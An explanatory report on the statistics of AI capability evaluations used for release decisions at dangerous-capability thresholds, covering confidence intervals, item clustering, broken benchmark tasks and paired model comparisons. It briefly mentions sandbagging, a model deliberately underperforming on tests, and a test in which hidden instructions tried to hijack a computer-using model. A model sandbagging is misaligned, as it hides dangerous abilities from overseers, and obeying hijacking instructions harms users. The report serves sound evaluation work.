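# Statistical reliability of AI model evaluations for release decisions at capability thresholds

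## What capability thresholds are and what test scores must show

A capability threshold is a level of ability at which an AI developer has committed in advance to add safeguards, restrict access to a model or withhold it. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a report from an industry body, lists safety frameworks by Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI that work in roughly this way. The abilities are mostly those that could help someone build weapons of mass destruction or mount serious cyberattacks, and those that would let AI systems carry out AI research on their own. Developers test their models for these abilities, but each score is only an estimate of what the model can do, because it comes from a limited number of tasks. Errors in that estimate can lead to the wrong release decision.

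Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, compare capability thresholds with two alternatives. A compute threshold is based on the amount of computation used to train a model, which is easy to measure but a poor guide to danger. A risk threshold limits the likelihood and severity of harm, which are closer to what matters, but nobody can yet estimate them reliably for AI. Koessler and colleagues recommend that companies use risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds and then rely mainly on the capability thresholds. Companies that do this still have to infer a model's ability from its test score, and the harm it could cause from its ability. Statistics helps mainly with the first inference.

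### Anthropic's two weapons thresholds

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) sets one threshold for known chemical and biological weapons (CB-1) and another for new ones (CB-2). A model reaches CB-1 if it can "significantly help" people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain and then deploy weapons that could do catastrophic damage. It reaches CB-2 if it can "functionally substitute" for expertise whose scarcity is now a barrier to new weapons. The test for CB-2 is whether a well-funded team could use the model for work that would otherwise require recruiting one of a small number of world-leading specialists.

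The thresholds are conditional promises, which Anthropic calls "if-then" commitments. At CB-1 the company promises to maintain or improve several protections: classifiers that block dangerous exchanges, access controls for trusted users who need exemptions, continual searches for ways around the safeguards, and security against theft of the model. At CB-2 it promises protections at least as strong across a wider set of uses, and recommendations to policymakers on detecting and responding to the most likely threats. Neither promise obliges Anthropic to hold the model back. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision on whether the risk assessment is adequate and on the deployment plans that follow from it.

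Neither definition contains a number, and Anthropic writes that it cannot yet give highly specific detail in advance about which evaluations will decide whether a model has passed a threshold. In practice, it sets marks on individual tests and weighs the results together. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 reports mixed results. The model scored 0.81 and 0.87 on two long virology tasks, where Anthropic regards anything above 0.80 as notable. It scored 0.58 on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of virology questions with images, against an expert average of 0.221. On another test, the model had to provide DNA fragments that would evade gene synthesis companies' screening. It met all five criteria for 1 of 10 pathogens, while even the lower of Anthropic's two levels of concern on that test requires all 10.

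Anthropic concluded from this evidence that Mythos 5.1 may cross CB-1. It said it is difficult to be fully confident whether any model does, and it treated Mythos 5.1 as having the capability. It decided that the model falls short of CB-2, largely because expert testers found it weak at generating new ideas and prone to mistakes that only a specialist would catch. It still applied the expanded biology safeguards it had chosen for the model's predecessor. The classification alone does not determine the safeguards, since Anthropic (2026) reports on its Transparency Hub that it also placed the later Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 at CB-1 but not CB-2 and released them with narrower safeguards.

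Gekker, Segal and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?*, say a threshold should be reasonably convenient to measure, correspond strongly to a real threat, and be easy to resolve, meaning that experts who look at the results can agree on whether the model exceeds it. CB-1 does poorly on the last point because the company that wrote it cannot apply it with confidence. Anthropic (2026) also records in the policy's version history that it revised the threshold for new weapons in May 2026 to track the threat better. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the earlier wording covered models that could "significantly help" threat actors, and Anthropic accepts that its models may do so but judges that they do not meet the new wording. Greater statistical precision would not settle a disagreement of that sort, but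 it matters once a developer has set a cutoff and has to decide which side of it a model is on.

### Eighteen tasks out of forty

Suppose a developer has a suite of 40 tasks and has decided that a model able to solve 50% of such tasks has reached the threshold. The developer tests a checkpoint, a copy of the model saved during training, and it solves 18 tasks, or 45%. It needed 20, so on a simple pass-or-fail reading it is below the threshold.

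Each of the 40 tasks is an *item*, meaning one question or task in an evaluation. A *run* is one attempt by the model at an item. Language models generate their answers partly by chance, so the same model can solve an item on one run and fail it on the next. Here the checkpoint gets one run at each item, but developers often use many. Anthropic tested whether hidden instructions could hijack Claude Fable 5.1 while it operated a computer, and counted 2,800 attempts, 200 at each of 14 test cases. Those runs measure precisely how the model does on the 14 cases, but they are much weaker evidence of how it would do on other cases.

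The *true rate* is the success rate the model would have over the whole population of relevant tasks and runs. A finite test can only estimate it. The threshold applies to the true rate because someone trying to cause harm would not be limited to the 40 tasks in the suite.

The *standard error* is how far an estimate typically falls from the quantity it estimates because of sampling alone. For 18 successes in 40, it is about 8 percentage points, which is more than the 5 points between the checkpoint and the threshold.

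A *confidence interval* expresses the same information as a range. If the test were repeated many times, intervals computed this way would contain the true value in a stated share of the repetitions, usually 95%. The checkpoint's 95% interval runs from roughly 30% to 60%, and the threshold is well inside it. The next section gives the formulas.

A verdict of "below the threshold" alone omits all of this. The table gives the chance of each verdict for several true rates, assuming the developer drew the 40 tasks independently and at random from the relevant population.

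| True rate | Chance of 20 or more successes ("reached") | Chance of 19 or fewer ("not reached") |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 13% | 87% |
| 45% | 32% | 68% |
| 50% | 56% | 44% |
| 55% | 79% | 21% |
| 60% | 93% | 7% |

A checkpoint exactly on the threshold would get the reassuring verdict 44% of the time. It would score 18 or lower in 32% of repetitions, and even a checkpoint with a true rate of 55% would do so in 13%. The observed score is therefore not unusual for a model that has crossed the threshold.

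A *missed crossing* occurs when the test places a model below the threshold although its true rate has reached it. At a true rate of 55%, this happens about one time in five. A *false alarm* occurs when the test places a model at or above the threshold although its true rate is lower. At a true rate of 45%, this happens about one time in three. According to Gekker and colleagues, missing a dangerous capability can lead to decisions with serious risks, while an overly strict evaluation needlessly restricts a useful model and may leave people distrusting the evaluation by the time a real danger appears.

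*Statistical power* is the probability that a test detects a difference of a given size when that difference exists. The 40-task suite has 93% power to flag a checkpoint whose true rate is 60%, and 79% power at 55%. A claim that a test "has good power" therefore means little without the size of the difference. The developer can increase power by lowering the trigger, but this also increases false alarms. If 16 successes were enough for a verdict of "reached", missed crossings at a true rate of 55% would fall from 21% to 2%, but false alarms at 45% would rise from 32% to 79%. The decision rule should settle which trigger is sensible, based on the consequences of each error.

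### Capability, ranking and the threshold

People use the same scores to estimate how capable a model is, to decide which of several variants is best, and to judge whether the true rate is below the threshold. (A *model variant* is a version being compared with others, such as one of two checkpoints, or the same model with different tools.) The scores can be good enough for one of these purposes and useless for another.

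A score of 18 out of 40 shows that the checkpoint can solve some of these tasks but not reliably, and it helps a researcher judge whether the suite is too easy or too hard. A second checkpoint that solved 21 would look better and would fall on the other side of the 50% threshold. But two checkpoints with the same true rate of 45% would differ by three or more tasks in over half of all repetitions, if their results were independent, so the ranking is close to worthless. It is also uncertain whether the first checkpoint's true rate is below 50%, for the reasons in the table.

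The pattern is different if the checkpoints solve 5 and 7 tasks. Their order is still uncertain, but both are clearly below the threshold, because a model with a true rate of 50% would solve 7 or fewer only about once in 47,000 repetitions. Something similar happened with the Virology Capabilities Test. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 5 scored 0.59 and Claude Mythos 5 scored 0.56 on the older version of the test. On an updated version the order reversed, with 0.55 for Opus 5 and 0.59 for Mythos 5. These results are little help in ranking the two models, but both models clearly beat the expert average of 0.221 on both versions.

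Sampling error matters less when a score is far from the threshold. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 5.5 scored 55.8% on an internal test of real engineering problems, against the 85% it would expect from a model able to replace its research staff. Even if the test had only 40 items, the standard error would be about 8 points, less than a third of the gap. Sampling error therefore casts little doubt on the conclusion that the model falls below the threshold, though the choice of 85% is open to question.

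Even a large number of runs may not be enough to rank two models. In the hijacking test, 2 of 2,800 attempts succeeded against Fable 5.1. Anthropic compares this with 5 successes against Opus 5 and calls the difference indistinguishable from noise, which a simple calculation supports. If both models were equally vulnerable and each attempt were independent, seven successes would split 5 to 2 or more unevenly about 45% of the time.

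Developers sometimes decide whether a model meets a threshold by ranking it against other models. In what the Frontier Model Forum calls a relative capability assessment, a new model that consistently scores lower than one already judged safe enough to release can also count as safe enough. Anthropic used this reasoning for Haiku 5.5. It estimated that the model was well below Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Mythos 5.1 at developing new weapons, and since those models do not meet CB-2, it concluded that Haiku 5.5 does not either. This approach saves a lot of testing, but an error in the ranking or in the judgment about the stronger model could make the conclusion wrong. Haiku 5.5 did outscore Mythos 5.1 on one part of one test, predicting the properties of RNA sequences, but it struggled to use those predictions in design, so the exception probably does not change the overall ranking.

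If even the cheaper tests cost too much to run on every variant, a developer may use a *surrogate model*, a statistical model that takes little compute and is fitted to observed scores to predict unmeasured ones. With full results for 20 of 200 checkpoints, a surrogate could suggest which of the other 180 to test next. Its predictions are affected by the noise in those 20 results and also have errors of their own. They may be accurate enough for drawing up a shortlist but far too imprecise to show that a particular checkpoint lies below 50%.

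### Errors that more items will not remove

Everything so far concerns *random error*, which comes from chance in which items are in the suite and how each run turns out. It shrinks slowly as the number of items grows, because halving the standard error takes four times as many items. At a score of 45%, the standard error is about 8 points with 40 items, 4 points with 160 and 2 points with 640. Human judgements have random error too, and the samples are often tiny. When Anthropic asked chemistry experts to rate the help that Mythos 5.1 gave them on a scale from 0 to 4, two found it comparable to a knowledgeable expert and a third gave it 0. With so few experts and such different ratings, another panel of three could easily have left a different impression.

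*Systematic error* pushes scores in a consistent direction, and adding items does not reduce it. Suppose the checkpoint can solve 55% of the relevant tasks but refuses to attempt one in five of the tasks it can solve. Its expected score is then 44%. With 40 items, the developer would expect 17 or 18 successes, much as in the example. With 4,000 items, the 95% interval would narrow to about 42% to 46%, which is entirely below the threshold and excludes the model's true rate of 55%.

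Refusals can make test scores too low, as can weak elicitation, meaning a poor choice of the prompts, tools and effort that bring out what a model can do. In 2024 Anthropic acknowledged that some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques such as prompting the model to reason step by step, although it thought the risk of a substantial underestimate was low. The Frontier Model Forum also warns of sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms. Other faults inflate scores. Gekker and colleagues point out that if a task was in the training data, the model may reproduce a solution from memory instead of using the research skill the test is meant to measure. Grading errors can raise or lower scores. Anthropic says the automatic scoring of its DNA screening test may reject some valid approaches and pass designs that would not work biologically. The company plans to retire the test.

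Systematic error can make a threshold verdict wrong without changing how model variants rank. If a clumsy test setup lowers every variant's score by 10 points, the best variant still tends to come first, but a model with a true rate of 55% appears to be at 45%. The ranking is only preserved when the error affects all variants alike. After the Virology Capabilities Test was updated to support newer models' thinking and effort settings, Opus 5 scored lower than before and Mythos 5 scored higher. The four scores alone are not enough to determine how much of that shift is noise and how much comes from the new setup.

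To look for systematic error, a developer has to change the test conditions and see whether the score changes. The Frontier Model Forum recommends varying prompts, comparing different kinds of assessment, and checking whether low scores reflect refusals. For much of its CB-1 testing, Anthropic used an earlier version of Mythos 5.1 without the training to decline harmful requests. That version still occasionally refused or underperformed on a small fraction of the biology tasks, but Anthropic believes this did not significantly affect its conclusions.

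## How uncertain a single test score is

The standard error of about 8 points for 18 successes in 40 comes from a short calculation. Score each item 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, and let p be the true rate. A single result then has variance p(1 − p), where variance means the average squared distance from the mean. The variances of independent results add up, so the number of successes in n items has variance np(1 − p). Dividing that number by n gives a success rate and divides the variance by n². The standard error is the square root of what remains:

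standard error = √(p(1 − p)/n)

Nobody knows p, so the developer uses the observed 0.45. The product 0.45 × 0.55 is 0.2475, and dividing by 40 gives 0.0062. The square root is 0.079, so the standard error is 7.9 percentage points. By the central limit theorem, the average of many independent results roughly follows the bell-shaped normal distribution, which has 95% of its values within 1.96 standard errors of the mean. The 95% confidence interval is therefore 45% plus or minus 15.4 points, or 29.6% to 60.4%.

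Few evaluators do even this much. According to *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026), only 16% of more than 400 published benchmark papers report any statistics. (A benchmark is a standard set of items that people use to compare models.)

The formula treats test items as random draws, but developers rarely choose them at random. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, addresses this by assuming that the test's questions were drawn from an infinite, unseen "super-population" of questions. The true rate is the mean score over that population. How well this assumption fits depends on who wrote the items. If a developer's staff wrote 40 tasks in the areas they knew best, the interval applies to the kind of tasks those staff would write, which may differ from the tasks an attacker would need done.

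### Where the normal approximation breaks down

If the checkpoint had solved none of the 40 tasks, the formula would give a standard error of zero and an interval from 0% to 0%, even though 40 failures don't prove that the model can never succeed. With 3 successes, the interval starts below zero, at −0.7%.

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) show in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* that these oddities are part of a wider problem. They drew 100 true rates evenly from between 0 and 1, and for each one simulated 200 tests at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 items). Because they knew the true rate behind each of the 80,000 tests, they could measure the coverage of each kind of interval, which is how often it contained the true rate. At 100 items, normal intervals that should have covered the true rate 95% of the time did so 92.5% of the time, so they missed it one and a half times as often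 as they should have. Bootstrap intervals, which come from repeatedly resampling the test's own results, also fell short.

The 92.5% is an average over all true rates, and coverage is worse near 0% and 100%. With 40 items and a true rate of 5%, a direct calculation gives the normal interval 87% coverage. In 13% of such tests, the model solves nothing and the interval contains only zero. These tests account for nearly all the misses, so the misses lead the developer to underestimate the model.

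The Wilson and Clopper-Pearson intervals avoid the collapse. The *Wilson interval* contains every true rate within 1.96 standard errors of the observed score, where the standard error is calculated from that true rate. With zero successes, its upper end is z²/(n + z²), where n is the number of items and z is 1.96. For 40 items, this is 8.8%. The *Clopper-Pearson interval* uses exact binomial probabilities. Its upper end is the true rate that gives a 2.5% chance of a score at or below the observed one, and its lower end is the true rate that gives a 2.5% chance of a score at or above it.

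A *Bayesian interval* starts from a prior, a distribution of the analyst's beliefs about the true rate before the test. If the prior treats all rates from 0 to 1 as equally likely, the updated distribution after s successes and f failures is Beta(1 + s, 1 + f), and the interval is the middle 95% of that distribution. Given the prior and the data, the true rate has a 95% probability of lying inside the interval. People often wrongly interpret confidence intervals this way.

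| 95% interval | 0 of 40 | 3 of 40 | 18 of 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0% to 0% | −0.7% to 15.7% | 29.6% to 60.4% |
| Wilson | 0% to 8.8% | 2.6% to 19.9% | 30.7% to 60.2% |
| Clopper-Pearson | 0% to 8.8% | 1.6% to 20.4% | 29.3% to 61.5% |
| Bayesian, uniform prior | 0.1% to 8.6% | 2.7% to 19.9% | 30.7% to 60.2% |

The choice of method hardly matters at 18 successes. It matters a good deal at 3, where the upper limit of the normal interval is about four points lower than the others. The normal interval is useless at zero successes, and a later section discusses what such a result can prove.

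Bowyer and colleagues recommend Wilson or Bayesian intervals and consider Clopper-Pearson intervals too wide. But Clopper-Pearson coverage never falls below 95%, so a developer more worried about missing a dangerous capability than about a false alarm might accept the extra width. Bayesian intervals depend on the choice of prior, which is a common objection to them. When Bowyer and colleagues simulated models whose true rates clustered in a narrow band, the uniform prior produced intervals that were too wide in small tests, but the problem faded fairly quickly as the tests grew.

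Miller recommends standard errors based on the central limit theorem for tests with many questions. Bowyer and colleagues agree that these work well with thousands of questions, but decline to name a minimum size for using the normal interval safely because it depends on the circumstances. The alternatives take a line or two of code, so there is little reason to risk the normal interval on a 40-item test.

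### Why more runs cannot replace more items

Writing new items is expensive, especially when they need a virologist or a security researcher. Running the same items again is usually cheaper, so developers are tempted to improve precision that way. Miller's framework can be used to calculate how much repeated runs improve it.

Each item has its own success probability, meaning the share of runs on which the model would solve it. Scores vary partly because these probabilities differ from item to item, and partly because runs of the same item turn out differently. If the developer runs each of n items K times and averages the results, the variance of the overall score is

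(between-item variance + between-run variance/K)/n

Adding items reduces both parts of the variance, but running the same items more times reduces only the between-run part. In Miller's worked example, the items' success probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1, which makes the between-item variance 1/12 and the average between-run variance 1/6. Compared with one run per item, two runs reduce the total variance by a third and four runs by half, but no number of runs can reduce it by more than two thirds. The table applies this example to suites of different sizes.

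| Items | Runs per item | Total runs | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 1 | 40 | 7.9 points |
| 40 | 4 | 160 | 5.6 points |
| 160 | 1 | 160 | 4.0 points |
| 40 | 10 | 400 | 5.0 points |
| 400 | 1 | 400 | 2.5 points |
| 40 | unlimited | unlimited | 4.6 points |

In Miller's example, running 40 tasks any number of times gives no more precision than running 120 tasks once each. If the model is more consistent than in that example, repetition helps even less. Suppose the checkpoint always solves the same 18 tasks and always fails the other 22. Ten runs of each task give 180 successes in 400, but the standard error is still about 8 points because the extra runs add no new information.

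An analyst who treats those 400 runs as independent gets a standard error of 2.5 points and an interval from 40.1% to 49.9%. The interval excludes the 50% threshold, so the checkpoint appears safely below it. Miller warns against pooling runs this way. The right procedure is to average the runs of each item, then compute the standard error from those averages. For the same reason, Anthropic's 2,800 hijacking attempts on 14 test cases count as close to 14 observations for estimating how the model would do on other cases.

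Miller also advises against lowering the *temperature*, the setting that controls how random the model's word choices are, just to make the runs agree. Suppose the success probabilities in a true-or-false test are spread evenly from 0 to 1. At a temperature of zero, the model either always gets an item right or always gets it wrong. The between-run variance disappears, but the between-item variance triples from 1/12 to 1/4, so the total variance for a single run is unchanged and averaging over runs can no longer reduce it. Lowering the temperature to zero can also change the expected score, which rises from 67% to 75% if the probabilities are spread evenly from one third to 1.

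When a model answers multiple-choice questions without reasoning first, the evaluator can score each question by the probability the model assigns to the correct answer. This is better than repeating the test because it gives the same result as averaging unlimited runs. The method does not work for long tasks that involve tools or written reasoning.

### Items that share a source

More items make a score more certain only if they are separate pieces of evidence. Suppose the 40 tasks come from eight software projects, five tasks from each, and the checkpoint solves 5, 5, 4, 2, 1, 1, 0 and 0 of them. The total is still 18, but the model evidently does well on some projects and poorly on others, so a different eight projects could have given a very different total.

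Miller's correction is the *clustered standard error*. The calculation subtracts the mean score from every item's result and adds up the differences within each cluster, which here is a project. It then squares the eight totals, adds the squares, divides by n² and takes the square root. An average project would have 2.25 successes, so the totals range from −2.25 to 2.75 and their squares add up to 31.5. Dividing by 1,600 and taking the square root gives a standard error of 14 percentage points instead of 7.9, which widens the interval to roughly 17% to 73%.

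Miller found corrections of this size in real results from Anthropic's models. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about 588 passages, and clustering by passage raised the standard error from 0.44 to 1.34 points. On MGSM, a set of 250 mathematics problems in several languages, it rose from 0.86 to 1.62 points. On RACE-H, it rose by only about 10%.

A rule from survey sampling predicts how much precision is lost when test items share a source. If each source supplies m items, the score's variance is 1 + (m − 1)ρ times what it would be for unrelated items. The intraclass correlation, ρ, is roughly the share of the variance in results that lies between sources. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, checked this rule on GSM-Symbolic, which generates many variants of school mathematics problems from templates. Across repeated draws of 100 problems, the score's standard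 deviation was 2.7 points when the problems came from 100 templates and 9.2 points when they came from 10. Ordinary 95% intervals were about equally wide in both designs, so their coverage fell from 99% to 51%.

The precision lost by drawing tasks from the same source depends heavily on the benchmark. SWE-bench Verified has 500 programming tasks from 12 code repositories, and for a typical system only about 3% of the variance lay between repositories. Even so, Qiu calculated that 40 tasks from two repositories gave only as much information as about 26 tasks picked at random.

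Clustered methods need a fair number of clusters. When Qiu resampled whole sources to compute the intervals, coverage was 85% with 10 templates, 53% with two repositories and 0% with one, because one repository gives no information about how repositories differ. The 14 points for the eight projects may therefore still be too low. Qiu got better results by estimating ρ from other data, such as earlier systems' results on the same benchmark, and widening the ordinary interval accordingly. This brought coverage back to between 93% and 98% on the concentrated designs. It did not work for the chance of at least one success in 16 attempts, where coverage was as low as 76%, and safety testing needs that measure because an attacker can usually try again.

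### A fixed benchmark or a wider population

Whether the choice of items counts as a source of error depends on what the score is supposed to measure. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) report *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (AI 800-3; Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey et al., February 2026) distinguishes two quantities that evaluators often confuse. *Benchmark accuracy* is performance on the fixed set of items in the test, while *generalized accuracy* is performance on all potential items similar to them.

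In Miller's example of 40 items with 10 runs each, the standard error is 2 points if the developer only wants to know how the model does on those 40 items, because the choice of items then causes no error. If the developer wants to know how the model would do on other items like them, the standard error is 5 points. A capability threshold is about the model's true success rate across all such items, so the 5-point standard error applies.

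NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the publication, explains which interval to use for which purpose. The usual calculation, the standard deviation of the item results divided by √n, is valid for generalized accuracy but gives needlessly wide intervals for benchmark accuracy. If evaluators report an interval without saying which accuracy they are estimating, readers can't tell whether it is the right width.

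Keller and colleagues also try a different approach, the *generalized linear mixed model*. In its simplest form, it describes the chance p that a given model succeeds on a given item as

log(p/(1 − p)) = model effect + item effect

The left side is the logarithm of the odds of success, which, unlike a probability, can take any value. Each language model has its own fixed number. The item effects are random draws from a normal distribution whose spread the analyst estimates. *Beyond State-of-the-Art* (2026) used this kind of statistical model to compare language models that answered yes-or-no questions about 200 scientific papers, with a fixed effect for each question and a random effect for each paper.

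To get generalized accuracy from a fitted model, the analyst averages the predicted success rate over the whole distribution of item effects, rather than using the rate for an average item. For example, if the model effect is −0.3 and the item effects have a standard deviation of 2, the checkpoint would solve an item of average difficulty 43% of the time, but its success rate over all items would be about 45%. Averaging over the estimated effects of the items in the test would give benchmark accuracy instead. In its published comparison, however, NIST uses mixed models only for generalized accuracy, and uses plain averages for both generalized and benchmark accuracy.

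Keller and colleagues tested 22 language models on three benchmarks. Mixed-effects models gave estimates of generalized accuracy similar to those from plain averages, but with narrower intervals. The narrower intervals depend on extra assumptions, such as normally distributed item effects, and NIST says the gain in precision holds when the statistical model is well specified. An analyst can check some of these assumptions against the data, but a 40-item suite would provide little data for doing so.

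The same statistical models separate variance between questions from variance between runs, so evaluators can use them to decide whether to add questions or repeat existing ones. NIST gives the example of two sets of tasks on which the tested AI models averaged roughly 83%. On word problems about simple tables, results were consistent for each question but differed more between questions. On questions about whether an argument was logically valid, repeated answers to the same question varied more. Extra runs would therefore help more with the logic questions, while the table problems would benefit more from new questions.

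Real evaluations can have more layers than this, with runs grouped within items, items within subject areas, and several models tested on the same items. The UK's AI Security Institute found that conventional methods overestimate or underestimate what a model can do because they do not track uncertainty across these layers, so it built HiBayES, a Bayesian framework for such data.

### Broken items

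All these methods assume that each result correctly shows whether the model could do the task. Suppose that 12 of the 40 tasks are broken. If they reject even correct solutions, all 18 of the checkpoint's successes came from the 28 sound tasks, and its success rate on those is 64%. If they accept any answer, only 6 successes came from the sound tasks, and the rate is 21%. Both rates are outside the 30% to 60% interval, and each has its own sampling error.

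Realistically, 30% of a benchmark's tasks can be broken. In July 2026, OpenAI published *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an audit of the 731 public tasks in SWE-bench Pro, a harder successor to SWE-bench Verified. An automated filter flagged 286 suspicious tasks, which AI agents under human supervision and a panel of software engineers then reviewed separately. The agents' review found 200 broken tasks (27.4% of all 731) and the engineers found 249 (34.1%), and OpenAI estimated the share at about 30%. The reviewers would have missed any broken tasks that the filter didn't flag. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, an independent audit of the whole set, nevertheless gave a lower estimate, with 15% to 24% of tasks judged unsolvable.

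The flaws can raise or lower scores. Some tests reject working solutions for lacking details that the instructions never mention, and some instructions are incomplete or misleading. Other tests check too little and let incomplete solutions pass. The engineers found this last flaw in 9.4% of the benchmark, while the agents found it in 4.1%, so the size of the upward error is uncertain.

The best models had reached a pass rate of 80.3%. Over 731 tasks, that score has a standard error of 1.5 points and a 95% interval of about 77% to 83%. But if 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that solved every sound task would score only 70%, so at least 10 points of the score must come from tasks that OpenAI considers broken. Models may have passed some of these because the tests were weak or because they had memorised the expected solutions. The reviewers may also have called some tasks broken that were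 only difficult.

A test's own makers can badly misjudge how many errors it contains. Epoch AI runs FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. Its *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* reported known, uncorrected errors in only 2% of problems and took 10% as a conservative figure. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* reports that by June the group had dealt with errors in 42% of problems, correcting 135 and removing 12, which left 338.

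With the original 350 problems, the standard error of a score near 50% is under 3 points, whether 2% or 42% of the problems have errors. The news digest backlist reports that the corrections raised all scores and left the rankings broadly similar. Using the old version would therefore have made little difference when comparing models, but it would have underestimated a model being checked against a fixed score.

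Developers have to find such errors by inspecting the items, and both audits show that AI models now make this easier. Until then, developers can at least recompute the score under the best and worst assumptions about the suspect items, as with the 21% and 64% above. They also have to check the graders. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* warns that running statistical tests on an AI judge's raw scores is the most dangerous choice an analyst can make, because if the judge is biased, even a narrow confidence interval will be centered on the wrong value.

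OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement for SWE-bench Verified, whose items the company no longer trusted. OpenAI withdrew that recommendation five months later. It says such results inform its deployment and safety decisions, including those under the framework that contains its capability thresholds.

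## How many test items it takes to rank two model variants

A developer comparing two checkpoints needs the difference between their scores, which can be more precise than the separate scores suggest. Suppose the checkpoint in the earlier example solved 18 of 40 tasks and a second checkpoint solves 21. If each had attempted a different set of 40 tasks, the variances of the two scores would add up, and the 7.5-point gap would have a standard error of 11.1 points. Part of that error comes from the choice of tasks, since one set may happen to be easier. When both checkpoints attempt the same 40 tasks, an easy set raises both scores, so much of this part of the error cancels out in the difference.

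### Only disagreements carry information

Give each shared item a value of 1 if only the second checkpoint solves it, −1 if only the first does, and 0 if both solve it or both fail. The average of these values is the observed gap. Let d be the true gap and q the share of items on which the checkpoints disagree. The square of the value is 1 for every disagreement and 0 otherwise, so its mean is q, and the variance of a single item's value is q − d². For n items:

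variance of the gap = (q − d²)/n

Suppose the second checkpoint solves five tasks that the first fails, and the first solves two that the second fails. The checkpoints disagree on 7 of 40 tasks, so the disagreement rate q is 0.175 and the standard error is 6.5 points instead of 11.1.

McNemar's test (1947) ignores the 33 tasks on which the checkpoints agree, because they don't help show which one is better. If the two checkpoints were equally capable, each disagreement would be a fair coin toss, and, as in the hijacking test, a split at least as uneven as 5 to 2, in either direction, would occur by chance 45% of the time. Even if the second checkpoint had solved all 18 tasks that the first solved and three more, a 3 to 0 split in either direction would occur by chance 25% of the time. For a two-sided test to be significant at the 5% level, there must be at least six disagreements, and if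 there are exactly six, all must favor the same checkpoint.

In *When LLMs get significantly worse*, Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026) use a one-sided version of this test to check whether a model loses accuracy when engineers make it cheaper to run. They calculate that if two versions each solve about half the items and disagree on 10%, ignoring the pairing overstates the standard error of the accuracy difference by a factor of about 2.2. In one case, a version of Llama 3.1 8B with lower numerical precision scored 0.79 points below the original across several benchmarks. The paired test gave a p-value of about 0.00002, meaning that a loss this consistent would almost never arise by chance if the two versions were equally accurate.

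Kübler and colleagues recommend dropping items that are unlikely to produce a disagreement, and found a way to cut one large benchmark by almost half while keeping most of the useful items. The trimmed test can rank variants with fewer items, but its scores no longer estimate the true rate over all relevant tasks, so a developer can't compare them with a capability threshold.

### From the gap to the number of items

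Miller gives a formula for the number of items a paired comparison needs:

n = (z₁ + z₂)² × (ω² + σ_A²/K_A + σ_B²/K_B)/d²

Here d is the smallest gap the developer wants to detect. The false-positive rate determines z₁, which is 1.96 for a two-sided 5% test, and the power determines z₂, which is 0.84 for 80% power. Each variant has its own success probability on each item, and ω² is the variance across items of the difference between those probabilities. The other two terms are the between-run variances of variants A and B, divided by the number of runs per item. With one run per item, the terms in the second bracket add up to q − d².

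In Miller's worked example, the developer wants to detect a gap of 3 points, there is no between-run variance and ω² is 1/9. The formula gives 969 questions, and Miller suggests that new tests have at least 1,000. He derives the 1/9 from item scores that are spread evenly from 0 to 1 and have a correlation of 0.5 between the two models. But that correlation gives 1/12, which lowers the requirement to about 730 questions, while 1/9 corresponds to a correlation of one third. The error doesn't affect the formula, but correcting it shows how much the required number of questions depends on the similarity of the models.

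If two variants disagree on 20% of items and have a true gap of 5 points, the variance for one item is 0.2 − 0.0025 = 0.1975. Dividing by the squared gap gives 79. The developer then multiplies this by a number that depends on the standard of proof. If the better variant only has to score higher 80% of the time, the multiplier is 0.84², or 0.71. For 95% it is 1.64², or 2.7, and for a two-sided 5% test with 80% power it is (1.96 + 0.84)², or 7.85.

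| True gap | Better variant first 80% of the time | Better variant first 95% of the time | 5% test with 80% power | Same test with separate items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 56 | 214 | 620 | 1,570 per variant |
| 2 points | 354 | 1,350 | 3,920 | 9,810 per variant |

The last column assumes that both variants solve about half the items. The 80% and 95% standards count half of all ties as correct, and with 56 items the two variants would tie about 8% of the time.

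The 80% standard is enough for deciding which checkpoint to examine next, because a mistake there does little harm and later tests can correct it. The 95% standard is better for dropping a variant, because the developer may never look at it again. If a developer runs its expensive tests for dangerous capabilities on only one checkpoint and picks the weaker one by mistake, it will underestimate the capabilities of the model it is about to release.

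Neither standard protects against seeing a difference where there is none, because one of two equally capable variants will usually score higher by chance. A developer who wants to claim that one variant is more capable than another needs the significance test, which limits false claims to 5% of comparisons between equally capable variants.

Even with 620 items, a variant that solves half of them has a 95% interval of about 4 percentage points either side of its score, which may be too wide to place it above or below the threshold.

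### How often close variants disagree

The developer has to estimate q from earlier results. In *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, Singh (2026) compared compressed models with their originals in 1,707 pairings of a model and a test. In the typical pairing, the two versions disagreed on 12% of items. The median disagreement was 3% on MuSR, a reasoning test, 5% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and 14% on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge. Although GPQA is harder than MMLU, comparing two versions takes fewer items on GPQA because the versions disagree less often.

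Two model variants can have nearly equal scores even when each gets items right that the other gets wrong. In 145 of Singh's pairings, the compressed model had the same score as the original, but in 128 of these it got different items right. Singh also compared two compression methods, GPTQ and AWQ, on the same 1,000 school mathematics problems. The scores differed by only 0.58 points, but the two versions disagreed on 17.7% of the problems. Both methods use a small sample of text to set their parameters, and changing that sample reversed which method scored higher in 5 of 8 comparisons.

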